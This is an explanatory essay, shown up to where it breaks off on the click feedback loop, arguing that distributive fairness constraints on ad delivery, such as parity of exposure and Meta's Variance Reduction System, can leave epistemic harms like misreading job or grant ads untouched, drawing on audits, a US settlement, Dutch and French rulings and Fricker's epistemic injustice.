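# Why distributive fairness constraints on ad delivery can leave epistemic harms untouched

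## How an ad reaches a person, and two ways it can wrong them

Online advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google choose which ads to show each person. Some of those ads offer jobs, housing or credit, so researchers and regulators care about whom the platforms leave out. They usually judge fairness by comparing how many people in each group see an ad. Suppose an engineering firm advertises a vacancy to an audience of 100,000 women and 100,000 men, and the platform shows the ad to 10,000 of each. By that measure, women and men have fared equally. But the ad calls for a dominant, fiercely competitive engineer, and many of the women who see it decide that the firm wants somebody else and scroll on.

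The firm is invented, but experiments support the reaction. In *Evidence that gendered wording in job advertisements exists and sustains gender inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) wrote and tested job ads with more masculine than feminine wording. Participants assumed that more men worked in those occupations, and women found the jobs less appealing. The wording affected the jobs' appeal by changing whether women felt they would belong, not whether they thought they had the skills. The experimenters showed the ads to all participants, so unequal exposure cannot explain the result.

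### From the advertiser to the reader

Ali (2023), in *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, describes how an ad travels through Facebook's system. Other social networks have copied many of that system's features. The advertiser first creates the ad, which consists of text, an image, a headline and a link. It then sets a budget and an objective, such as showing the ad to as many people as possible or finding the people most likely to click. It also picks an audience. It can select people by age, location or interests that Facebook has inferred from their behaviour. It can also upload a list of email addresses and ask Facebook to find more people like those on the list.

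These choices are narrower for some ads. A protected group is defined by a trait, such as sex or race, on the basis of which the law or ethics forbids certain unequal treatment. United States law particularly protects access to jobs, housing and credit. After several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target ads for jobs, housing and credit by age, gender or ZIP code. It also uses a mix of software and human moderators to review every ad before running it. The content rules that Ali lists cover matters such as deception, sexual suggestion and misinformation, but not whether different groups of readers will be able to understand the ad.

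Next, the platform estimates how likely each person in the audience is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app. Instagram, which belongs to the same company as Facebook, tells its users that this estimate may draw on their activity on and off the company's services. The platform also scores the quality of the ad itself, based on feedback from people who viewed or hid it and on checks for faults such as sensationalised language. This score is the closest the platform comes to judging how an ad reads, but it doesn't measure how well any particular reader understands the ad.

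Whenever an ad space opens on someone's screen, the platform runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that person. The platform weighs each bid together with the quality score and the predicted chance that the person will act on the ad, so an ad that the person seems likely to click can beat one with a higher bid.

Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which people within an advertiser's selected audience actually see an ad. To find out how much that choice matters, Ali ran real job ads with the same target audience and budget. The platform showed ads for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was over 90% male and nearly 75% white. It showed ads for janitors' jobs to an audience that was, on average, nearly 75% female and nearly 60% Black, though the advertiser had asked for neither result.

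The person then reads the ad, ignores it or acts on it. The platform reports the ad's impressions, its reach and the number of people who clicked to the advertiser. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, and the same person can account for many. Reach is the number of different people who saw the ad at least once. If the platform shows the engineering ad once to each of 20,000 people, it records 20,000 impressions and a reach of 20,000. If it shows the ad four times to each of 5,000 people, it still records 20,000 impressions, but the reach is 5,000.

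Uptake is how a recipient makes sense of an ad's content, and none of these numbers measures it. The platform records the same thing, an impression without a click, whether someone scrolled past without reading, read carefully and declined, or misread the ad. It still uses these records to estimate people's interest. If masculine wording discourages women from clicking, the platform's estimate of women's interest in the job will tend to fall, and unless constrained, it will show the ad to fewer of them.

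### Fair shares

A distributive fairness constraint can stop this last tendency. It requires that impressions, opportunities or outcomes be allocated comparably across protected groups. Under parity of exposure, the platform must show the ad to the same share of each group, as it did when it showed the engineering firm's ad to 10% of women and 10% of men. Under equality of opportunity, people likely to act on the ad must see it at the same rate in each group. Both rules address a real injury, since a woman who never sees the vacancy cannot apply for it and will probably never know what she missed. Parity of exposure also has the considerable practical advantage that an auditor can check it by counting.

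### Wronging someone as a knower

Epistemic harm is harm to someone as a knower, in their capacity to learn, understand, interpret or be believed. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, argue that advertising can cause this harm even when it passes the usual statistical tests of fairness, because the harm arises from an ad's content and how people interpret it. They take their terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who distinguished two kinds of epistemic injustice.

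In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about who the speaker is. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes its main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man in Alabama in 1935, stands trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has so distorted their judgment.

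Fricker does not count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice. If a philosopher discounts a stranger's opinion on ethics because a university website wrongly lists him under medicine, she underrates him, but without prejudice. Fricker also denies that the wrong consists in getting less than one's fair share of a good. Credibility is not generally scarce, and how much a speaker should get depends on the evidence that he is telling the truth, not on how much others get. Most people looking at an ad are not trying to tell anyone anything, so testimonial injustice matters chiefly where people are themselves on display, as job candidates are on a recruitment site.

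Hermeneutical injustice is the wrong of being unable to make sense of important experience because shared interpretive resources, the concepts, labels and frames people use to understand their lives, are unjustly lacking. It can occur before anyone has had a chance to disbelieve the person wronged. Fricker's central example is Carmita Wood, and Clanchy (2023) tells her story in some detail in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*.

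Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she was promoted and came into regular contact with a distinguished professor, who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm, which several doctors failed to relieve. She resigned in 1974 after the university turned down her request for a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could not find a way to describe what had happened and said only that her reasons were "personal". The state denied her claim and her appeal.

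In 1975 she sought help from Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a speak-out. To advertise the event, they needed a name for the behaviour, and they settled on "sexual harassment".

The missing concept was a second injustice, on top of the professor's conduct, because it stopped Wood from explaining herself to an official on whom her income depended. Such a gap is unjust, and not merely unlucky, because of where it comes from. Bartlett (2022) explains in *Children and Marginalization* that when a society marginalises people in some part of their lives, its shared concepts leave out their experiences there, so they can think or talk about those experiences only in a half-formed way. An ad for fly-fishing tackle may baffle people who do not fish, but this is not unjust,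 because nobody has shut them out of anything and little of importance to them is at stake.

Nobody has to intend this result, either. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, points out that a hearer may sincerely try to understand and still fail for lack of shared concepts. Listening more carefully helps somewhat, but it does not remove the inequality that produced the gap, so the injustice tends to persist even among people of good will.

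Fricker originally held that Wood could not make sense of her treatment even to herself. Clanchy reports that several later philosophers doubt this, because Wood chose to take her trouble to a feminist group. It is much less disputed that she could not explain it to the official. Fricker later used a broader wording, on which hermeneutical injustice puts people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding an experience, in getting others to understand it, or in both. This wording seems better for advertising too, since a person may understand her situation well enough and still lack a term that an employer, a doctor or a court would recognise.

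In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl distinguish between forming a concept, adopting it collectively, and applying it to a particular case. They illustrate the last with Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*, who is sexually assaulted on a bus. Everyone around her has the concept she needs, but she does not manage to apply it to herself. Ads seldom introduce new concepts, but they can bring an existing concept to people who have not met it, or who have met it without seeing that it applies to them.

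Quaresmini and colleagues therefore treat ad delivery as a way of distributing interpretive resources, and identify two ways it can go wrong. In deprivation, useful concepts never reach a group. In distortion, a group sees a subject framed so often in a narrow or misleading way that its members come to misinterpret it. Wood and the others found their concept by exchanging stories, but Milano and Prunkl worry that personalised media tend towards epistemic fragmentation, in which people cannot see what others are shown and so cannot compare experiences.

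### Information, concepts and belief

A person can lack information, lack the concepts to interpret it, or not be believed, and these problems need different remedies. The woman who never saw the engineering vacancy lacks information. Fricker, following the philosopher David Coady, accepts that this too can be an epistemic injustice, a distributive one in which someone gets less than a fair share of a good such as education or expert advice. A rule about who sees an ad addresses this problem directly.

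Wood knew what the professor had done and how often, and more facts about it would not have helped her at the benefits office. Robinson had both the facts and the words for them. The jurors understood what he told them but did not believe it.

These troubles often occur together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* entry describes women who suffered from postnatal depression before medicine recognised it as a serious condition. Husbands, doctors and friends doubted the women's accounts because they lacked the concepts to see the condition as an illness. Supplying the concept would have done more for the women's credibility than any appeal to their listeners' fairness.

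A person can also receive a generous share of goods and still suffer an epistemic wrong. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, take an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris, a Black pupil at a mostly white school, gets more help than his classmates because his teacher assumes that he is less capable and comes from a broken home. She even applies on his behalf for a scholarship reserved for children of single parents who rent. When he tells her that he has two parents and that they own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." She wrongs him as a knower even though he receives more resources than his classmates. The example shows only that this can happen, and we would need evidence to know how often it happens in advertising.

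The engineering ad is harder to classify than any of these. The women who scrolled on had the information, and nobody disbelieved them, since they had not said anything. Their reaction resembles one that Fricker imagines in a group whose members do not vote because "People like us aren't political", although no one in particular is stopping them. Whether it amounts to hermeneutical injustice depends on how the reader interprets her own reaction. Suppose a woman feels put off, has never come across the idea that wording can have this effect, and concludes that she has the wrong temperament for engineering. She has misread her own experience because she lacks a concept that would explain it. Another woman may recognise the style at once and infer, correctly, that the firm is a bad place for women to work. She has understood the ad, and her complaint against the firm is not one of hermeneutical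 injustice.

A platform can fully satisfy a distributive fairness constraint while members of one group still fail more often than others to understand the ads they see, cannot compare them with what others see, or are disbelieved when they are the ones shown. The constraint may spread exposure fairly and still leave these harms in place, because it governs who sees an ad, not what happens once someone reads it.

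## What the fairness constraints measure and what they achieve

Concern about discrimination on Facebook began with advertisers, who could once use gender, age and "ethnic affinity" to decide who would see a job ad. Facebook restricted this targeting under a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations. As part of the same changes, it altered its tool for finding people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers so that it ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Auditors found that the new version still produced biased audiences. Removing a trait from the data does little good if people's other behaviour reveals it. Facebook, now called Meta, later stopped offering the tool for job, housing and credit ads, according to its *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023).

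By then researchers had also found that delivery could skew when the advertiser had done nothing to cause it. Ali and his colleagues published their work with the lumber and janitor ads in 2019. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the same experiments, Facebook delivered ads for taxi-driving jobs mostly to Black users and ads for supermarket cashier jobs disproportionately to women.

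An ad's audience can become skewed in two main ways. In a competitive spillover, other advertisers drive up the price of reaching one group. If a cosmetics company bids only for women while an engineering firm bids the same amount for everyone, the engineering firm will lose more of its auctions for women and end up with a mostly male audience. The platform's predictions of who will click can have the same effect. Meta gives the example of women who have had fewer role models in physics and so show less interest in physics careers. A system that learns from their clicks will carry that disparity into ad delivery.

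More recent tests have found the same pattern in several countries. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook. The countries tested included the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that 90.9% of the ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women. These figures show that delivery was skewed but not why, since spillovers and predicted clicks produce the same skew.

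### Two definitions of an equal share

Let D = 1 mean that the platform shows someone the ad, and Y = 1 that the person would click on it if they saw it. Parity of exposure, which computer scientists usually call statistical parity, is the condition

P(D = 1 | women) = P(D = 1 | men)

where P(D = 1 | women) is the probability that a woman in the audience sees the ad. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who would click:

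P(D = 1 | Y = 1, women) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, men)

Even a platform that predicts clicks perfectly can satisfy equality of opportunity without satisfying parity of exposure. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 women in the engineering firm's audience would click on its ad, and 10,000 of the 100,000 men. If the platform showed the ad only to those 15,000 people, it would satisfy equality of opportunity, because everyone who would click would see the ad, but it would fail parity of exposure, because 10% of men and only 5% of women would see it.

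Equality of opportunity directs a job ad to people who want it and takes their number as given, but that number depends partly on the ad. If 8,000 women would have clicked on a neutrally worded version, the masculine wording has put off 3,000 of them. Those 3,000 now count as people who would not click, so the platform can show the ad to none of them and still satisfy equality of opportunity, though parity of exposure would count them.

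The rules also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An auditor can check parity of exposure by counting who saw the ad. Checking equality of opportunity also requires knowing how many people who never saw the ad would have clicked on it, which nobody observes. The platform has only estimates based on earlier clicks.

A regulator also cannot avoid the choice by demanding every kind of fairness at once. Predictive parity, another common criterion, requires that the people who see an ad click on it at the same rate in each group. If the groups differ in how likely they are to click, no platform can satisfy all the usual criteria together, except in degenerate cases.

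### What the constraints do to a profit-seeking platform

Baumann and colleagues simulated a platform that cares only about its own gain, and then imposed various constraints on it. Whenever the job ad competes for a space on someone's screen, the platform either shows it or shows something else. Write α for what the advertiser pays for a click, p for the chance that this person will click, and β for what the platform would gain by showing something else. The job ad brings in α × p on average, so the platform shows it whenever

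p > β / α

Nothing in this rule refers to sex. It can still produce unequal results, because β may be higher for women than for men.

In the scenario that isolates competitive spillovers, women and men are equally likely to click on the job ad. The average chance is about 4.8%, but most people's chance is close to zero and a few people's is high. A click is worth 0.20 to the platform, and showing a man something else is worth 0.03, so the platform shows a man the job ad only if his chance of clicking is above 15%. About 9% of men see it. Competition from other advertisers raises the value of showing a woman something else to 0.06. This raises the threshold for women to 30%, and only about 6% of them see the job ad.

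Parity of exposure requires the platform to show the ad to the same share of each group, and the most profitable share is about 7%. More women and fewer men see the ad, which is what the rule's supporters want. The increase among women is slightly smaller than the decrease among men, so the total audience shrinks.

Stronger competition to advertise to women changes the result. Once a space on a woman's screen is worth more than 0.20, the platform loses money by showing her the job ad even if she is certain to click. Without a constraint, it would show the ad to 9% of men and no women. Under parity of exposure, if it shows the ad to men, it must also show it to women at a loss. When the value of women's spaces reached 0.353 in the simulation, the platform did best by showing the ad to nobody, including the men who would have seen it without the constraint.

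This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by reducing what the better-off group gets without giving the worse-off group more. Philosophers have long raised it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The objection may be somewhat weaker for jobs than for health advice, because applicants compete. A woman who hears of the vacancy from a friend has better odds if fewer men have seen it. Still, levelling down does not widen access to work, which is what the rule is meant to do.

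Baumann and colleagues found a simple way to stop the platform from reaching equality by withdrawing the ad. They required it to show the ad as many times under the fairness constraint as it would have without one. Women's exposure then rose, men's fell, and the platform bore the cost. In practice, a platform might pass that cost on to advertisers unless regulators stopped it.

The cost depends heavily on the constraint. In another scenario, without spillovers, women's average chance of clicking was as low as 0.5%, against 4.8% for men. At that extreme, parity of exposure cost the platform 4% of what it would otherwise have earned from the auctions in which the ad competed, while equality of opportunity cost about 0.01%. A platform free to choose its own definition of fairness would have a financial reason to choose equality of opportunity, which is also the one that outsiders can't easily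 check.

These results come from a model that leaves out details of real auctions, and the paper warns that those details might limit what a platform can do. The model measures users' benefit by the number of people who see the ad, and explicitly assumes that people benefit from such ads solely by seeing them. This assumption is reasonable for comparing delivery rules, but it means that a woman who sees the engineering ad and misreads it counts as a full success.

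### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The best-documented constraint on a real platform is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which came out of a lawsuit. On June 21, 2022, the United States sued Meta over how it targeted and delivered housing ads. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first case in which the government challenged algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled the same day. Meta agreed to build the system and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum under the Act at the time. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

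The system needs a baseline. It starts from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has received at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. It then works out each group's eligible ratio:

eligible ratio = all ad impressions received by eligible people in the group ÷ all ad impressions received by the whole eligible audience

This covers impressions from every advertiser over those thirty days. Once the new ad is running, the system calculates a delivery ratio:

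delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The variance is half the sum, across groups, of the absolute differences between the two ratios. This differs from variance in statistics. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, the platform would have had to show 100 of them to men instead of women to match the eligible ratios. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, once as one group's surplus and once as the other's shortfall.

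This is close to parity of exposure, but the baseline counts impressions rather than people. If an audience has equal numbers of women and men, but the men spend more time on Facebook and receive 60% of all the ads, their eligible ratio is 0.6. A housing ad then has a variance of zero if men receive 60% of its impressions. Meta chose this baseline because it cannot know in advance which eligible people will log in while the ad is running. It estimates from recent activity instead.

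The system uses the sex that users report. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, and sorts people into African American, Hispanic, white and other. Both the method and the categories are crude, but Meta does not ask users for their race, so it needs some estimate to apply a rule about racial shares.

When an ad starts running, the system first records a batch of impressions without adjusting delivery. It counts the people in each group who received them, adds random noise to protect privacy, and compares the result with the baseline. It then adjusts the ad's chances in later auctions, and repeats the measurement and adjustment after each batch until the campaign ends.

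The adjustment acts on the advertiser's bid. An ad's total value in Meta's auction is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. The system multiplies the bid by a further number. Suppose the housing ad's bid is 2.00, a particular woman's estimated action rate is 0.02 and the ad's quality score is 0.01. Its total value is 0.05, and it loses to a rival worth 0.06. With a multiplier of 1.5, its value rises to 0.07 and it wins.

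The component that chooses the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the person's past behaviour on the platform and the latest group totals, but not the person's gender. In earlier simulations, it learned which adjustments tend to bring the totals closer to the baseline for each kind of summary. It does not change the quality score. As Baumann and colleagues note, platforms do not estimate that score separately for each user, so it cannot reflect that an ad works well for one reader and badly for another.

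*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the targets that Meta and the government agreed on in January 2023. In each four-month reporting period, Meta has to keep the variance below a threshold for a given proportion of housing ads.

| Variance threshold | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
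|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the constraints. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variances from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no ads and receives no information about costs, so it can check Meta's arithmetic much better than Meta's data.

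### What the settlement's terms allow

Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet these targets without widening access much. Suppose the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, and the platform shows an ad for a flat once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives 100 impressions, so the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad.

The targets also give every ad equal weight, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta may miss the 10% threshold for race on 19% of the larger ads. To see how much that could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. They used political ads because Meta publishes data on their spending and audiences. If a platform exempted the largest 19% of these ads, 78.9% of all the impressions would escape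 the constraint. If it exempted 19% of the ads at random, about 19% of the impressions would. The calculation assumes that spending on housing ads is similarly concentrated in a few large campaigns. It illustrates what the terms permit and is not evidence that Meta exempts its biggest customers.

Finally, the terms do not prevent Meta from levelling down, since an ad can pass even if it reaches fewer people in every group.

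### An outside test

Imana and colleagues then tested the system itself by running the same ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, which turns the system on, so they used ads for other things and declared one copy of each as housing. The ads were for two universities, an insurance product, a financial product, a hair product that they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, and golf, which they expected it to show mainly to white men. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white women and men, and ran every comparison on three separate audiences, for a total of 36 pairs of ads, 18 for race and 18 for sex.

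Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 cases, so there was less to correct.

Some of this agreement could be an artefact of how the researchers estimated the eligible ratios. Outsiders cannot see the ratios Meta uses, so the researchers averaged the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads will tend to sit close to their own average. But the researchers also had Meta estimate how many people on their lists had accounts. The matched audiences were 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the estimated baselines of 42% and 45%. This makes it much more likely that the system was steering delivery towards the audience's make-up.

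On average, the system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. Meta had written that adjustments of this kind do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, since the price of an ad space also depends on the competing ads.

Imana and colleagues also checked which groups lost exposure to the hair product ad. In four of six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, which is levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure and the other did not gain as much. This was one ad on a small budget, so the proportion of four in six means little by itself. But the results show that the levelling down Baumann and colleagues had simulated can occur on a real platform.

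The Variance Reduction System may not account for all of the lost reach. Meta says that it also removes data related to protected traits from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, and poorer predictions could make delivery less efficient on their own. But removing the data probably does not explain the drop in variance. When the researchers declared the hair product as a job or credit ad, which should remove the same data, the skew mostly remained. Black users made up 55–60% of those audiences, compared with 60–65% with no declaration and 43–44% with the housing declaration.

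That comparison matters to the engineering firm because its vacancy would fall under the voluntary version. The variance of the ads declared as job or credit ads stayed above 10%, the level the settlement sets for most housing ads. Meta has not published targets for these categories, so it may hold them to a looser standard. The evidence again comes from a single ad, this time run on three audiences, but it suggests that the system does much less where no court supervises it.

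### Repairing the rule

All these faults concern how the platform distributes exposure, so a better distribution rule could correct them. The simplest change would be to count reach instead of impressions. In the example of the 100 men and one woman, men would then make up 99% of the audience, and the variance would rise from zero to about 49%. A regulator could set separate targets for large and small campaigns, so that a platform couldn't comply through small ones alone. The regulator could also forbid the platform to reduce an ad's total impressions, as in the simulation by Baumann and colleagues.

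Imana and colleagues tested an alternative to the Variance Reduction System by dividing the $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and running a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did for the same total budget. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and employers could not use this method themselves because Meta bars them from targeting by sex. But Meta could divide the budget for them, so the loss of reach seems to result from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

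Sometimes, though, reducing disparity does mean reaching fewer people. Ads for a US food assistance programme cost more to show to Spanish speakers than to English speakers, so each dollar shifted towards Spanish speakers lowers the total number of people who hear about the programme. A public agency might reasonably accept that, and research cited by Baumann and colleagues suggests that much of the public would support it. The settlement limited disparity without addressing this trade-off, and left the number of people reached to Meta.

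None of these repairs would change the text of the engineering ad. A delivery rule might also be able to account for what readers understand, but it would have to measure something other than impressions or reach.

### Regulators on skewed delivery

The Justice Department announced that the court would oversee Meta's compliance through June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether the court extended that term or whether Meta has kept the system running since. The settlement also left job ads to be challenged in other complaints. In December 2022, a group of women truck drivers filed a charge against Meta with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to their lawyers, in Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), they accused Meta of routinely discriminating against women and older people in choosing who sees job ads.

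On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, ruled on a complaint about job ads, brought by Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. The complaint drew on the Facebook tests. According to the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, 97% of the showings of receptionist ads in those tests went to women, and 96% of the showings of mechanic ads went to men. The institute found indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of one sex at a disadvantage.

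The complainants did not have to prove how the algorithm produced the skew. The test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. The institute held that Meta had failed to do so. Shifting the burden of proof in this way suits algorithms well, because only the company can look inside them.

In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used data including age, interests, location and gender. The tests had also found that some age groups saw the ads more than others, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

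France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It held that Meta's system indirectly discriminated against Facebook users by treating them differently because of their sex. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* names the complainants as Global Witness and two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported in November that Meta rejected the decision.

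Meta has said in its defense that it does not let employers target job ads by gender, and that anyone can search for the ads in its public Ad Library. The first point does not address the complaints, which were about delivery rather than targeting. The second is stronger, because a woman who never sees a vacancy in her feed can still look it up, although she would have to suspect that there was something to look for.

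The American settlement gave Meta numerical targets for housing ads. The Dutch institute set no figure, but held that Meta has a duty to monitor how far its advertising algorithm promotes stereotyping and to take steps to neutralise it. The evidence in the Dutch case was about who saw the ads, although the duty might seem to extend to what ads lead their readers to think, since stereotypes are beliefs about people. Global Witness had deliberately used neutral wording and pictures so that any skew would come from the platform and not from the ad. That design was right for a test of delivery, but it could not detect the kind of harm that the engineering firm's wording does.

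## Why equal exposure does not imply equal understanding

Some public agencies that advertise online try to reach women and men equally. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with an American state agency whose website offered advice and grants to people starting businesses. Google had been showing the agency's search ads to men more than to women. The researchers divided the budget among separate campaigns, which reduced the skew.

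A woman who sells cakes from her kitchen might see an ad for "entrepreneurs" and not realise that it means her. The agency recorded whether people who reached the website clicked certain links, which is better evidence of understanding than an impression. But those records could not distinguish a woman who misunderstood the ad from one who had no use for a grant.

### The argument and its premises

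The argument that equal exposure does not guarantee equal understanding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a platform satisfies parity of exposure depends only on who sees the ad and which group each person belongs to.
2. Whether someone who sees an ad understands it also depends on what the ad says and what the reader already knows.
3. The ad's content and readers' knowledge can favour one group over another without any change in who sees the ad.
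4. Therefore, a platform can satisfy parity of exposure while members of one group understand the ad less often than members of the other.

The first premise follows from the definition. An auditor needs only a list of the people in the audience, with each person's group and whether they saw the ad. The auditor would reach the same verdict even if nobody in the audience could read the ad. An ad's content does affect who sees it, because platforms use the content to predict who will click, but it doesn't affect the result once the auditor has the list.

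Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and the unknown users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, according to Corpus and Koenecke. An audit that compares only women and men leaves them out. Including them would improve the measurement of exposure, but auditors would still not learn anything about understanding.

Suppose a platform shows an ad written in English to 40% of the English speakers in its audience and 40% of the people who read only Spanish. Exposure is equal, but hardly anyone in the second group understands the ad.

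The conclusion is therefore true, but it is only a claim about what is possible, not about how often groups with equal exposure differ in understanding or by how much. An advertiser can easily foresee a language barrier, whereas the cake seller's mistake is harder to spot and may be rare. Quaresmini and colleagues assumed values for uptake in their simulations rather than measuring it. They ran versions in which one group understood better, the other did, or neither did. The simulations therefore cannot show which version is most realistic.

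To show that such a gap in understanding is an epistemic injustice, we must also show that it concerns something important and results from marginalisation. This is plausible if women miss the point of the grants ad because their society has long pictured business owners as men, but we would need to show it for each ad.

### A worked example: 160 people against 280

Suppose the agency's audience contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the platform shows the ad to 400 of each. Of those who see it, 40% of the women and 70% of the men understand what it offers and whom it is for. Quaresmini and colleagues assumed these average uptake rates in their main simulations. As a result, 160 women and 280 men understand the ad, even though the platform has satisfied parity of exposure exactly.

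In general, the number of people in a group who understand an ad is

group size × share who see the ad × share of those who understand it

Parity of exposure constrains only the middle term, which must be equal for both groups but can take any value. If the platform showed the ad to everybody, 400 women and 700 men would understand it. More women would benefit than before, but the gap between the groups would grow from 120 people to 300.

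For 280 women to understand the ad through changes in delivery alone, the platform would have to show it to 700 women, since only 40% of those who see it understand it. That breaks parity, because 70% of women would see the ad and only 40% of men. The platform could instead show it to only about 229 men, so that about 160 of them understood it. This would also break parity, and it would be levelling down, since fewer men would understand the ad and no more women would.

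These figures are for a platform that cannot tell which women are more likely to understand the ad. Suppose instead that it can identify 400 of the 1,000 women who each have a 70% chance of understanding the ad, while the other 600 each have a 20% chance. The average is still 40%. If the platform shows the ad only to the first 400, about 280 women will understand it, and parity holds. Delivery alone can equalise the totals in some cases, but here it does so by excluding the 600 women least likely to understand the ad, about 120 of whom would have understood it.

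Rewriting the ad avoids this. The agency might ask, "Do you sell things you make at home?" and then explain that people who do can apply. If the new wording raised the share of women who understood the ad to 70% and left men's share unchanged, 280 people in each group would understand it, with no change in delivery.

But rewriting an ad may affect who sees it. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *STEM and teens*, advertised science and engineering studies to high school students on social media. They randomly assigned some schools a version with the same images but headings that mentioned girls. The platform showed this version less overall. Girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click on the ad if they saw it, but girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys, although both cost the same to reach. An advertiser who rewrites an ad to help one group therefore needs to check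 its delivery again.

### Rules based on clicks

Equality of opportunity takes account of how people respond to an ad, but a platform can satisfy it even when fewer women than men understand the ad. Suppose that 5% of the people who understand the grants ad click on it, and nobody else does. If everyone saw it, 20 women and 35 men would click. A platform that shows the ad to a random 40% of each group will reach, on average, 8 of those 20 women and 14 of those 35 men. That is 40% in both cases, so the platform satisfies equality of opportunity.

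The same would be true if 2 or 200 women would click, because a random 40% of a group includes, on average, 40% of any part of it. This delivery also satisfies parity of exposure, so the two rules together still allow a gap of 160 against 280. The rules would allow a platform to choose its audience at random, although a platform that wants to make money would not do so.

The misreading does violate predictive parity, which requires equal click rates. With 8 clicks from 400 women and 14 from 400 men, the rates are 2% and 3.5%. An auditor would at least notice the difference. However, the platform could remove it by showing the ad to fewer women and choosing those most likely to click.

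*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a simulation in which women were less likely than men to click on an ad. The platform showed the ad only to people with a high chance of clicking, so the women and men who saw it clicked at similar rates even before any fairness rule applied. Parity of exposure made those rates diverge, because the platform then had to include women who were less likely to click. Equal click rates can therefore mean that the platform has left out the people who would have misread the ad.

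### The click feedback loop

A group that misreads an ad can also end up seeing it less. Fewer of its members click, so the platform predicts fewer clicks from them, and the ad loses more of the auctions to reach them.

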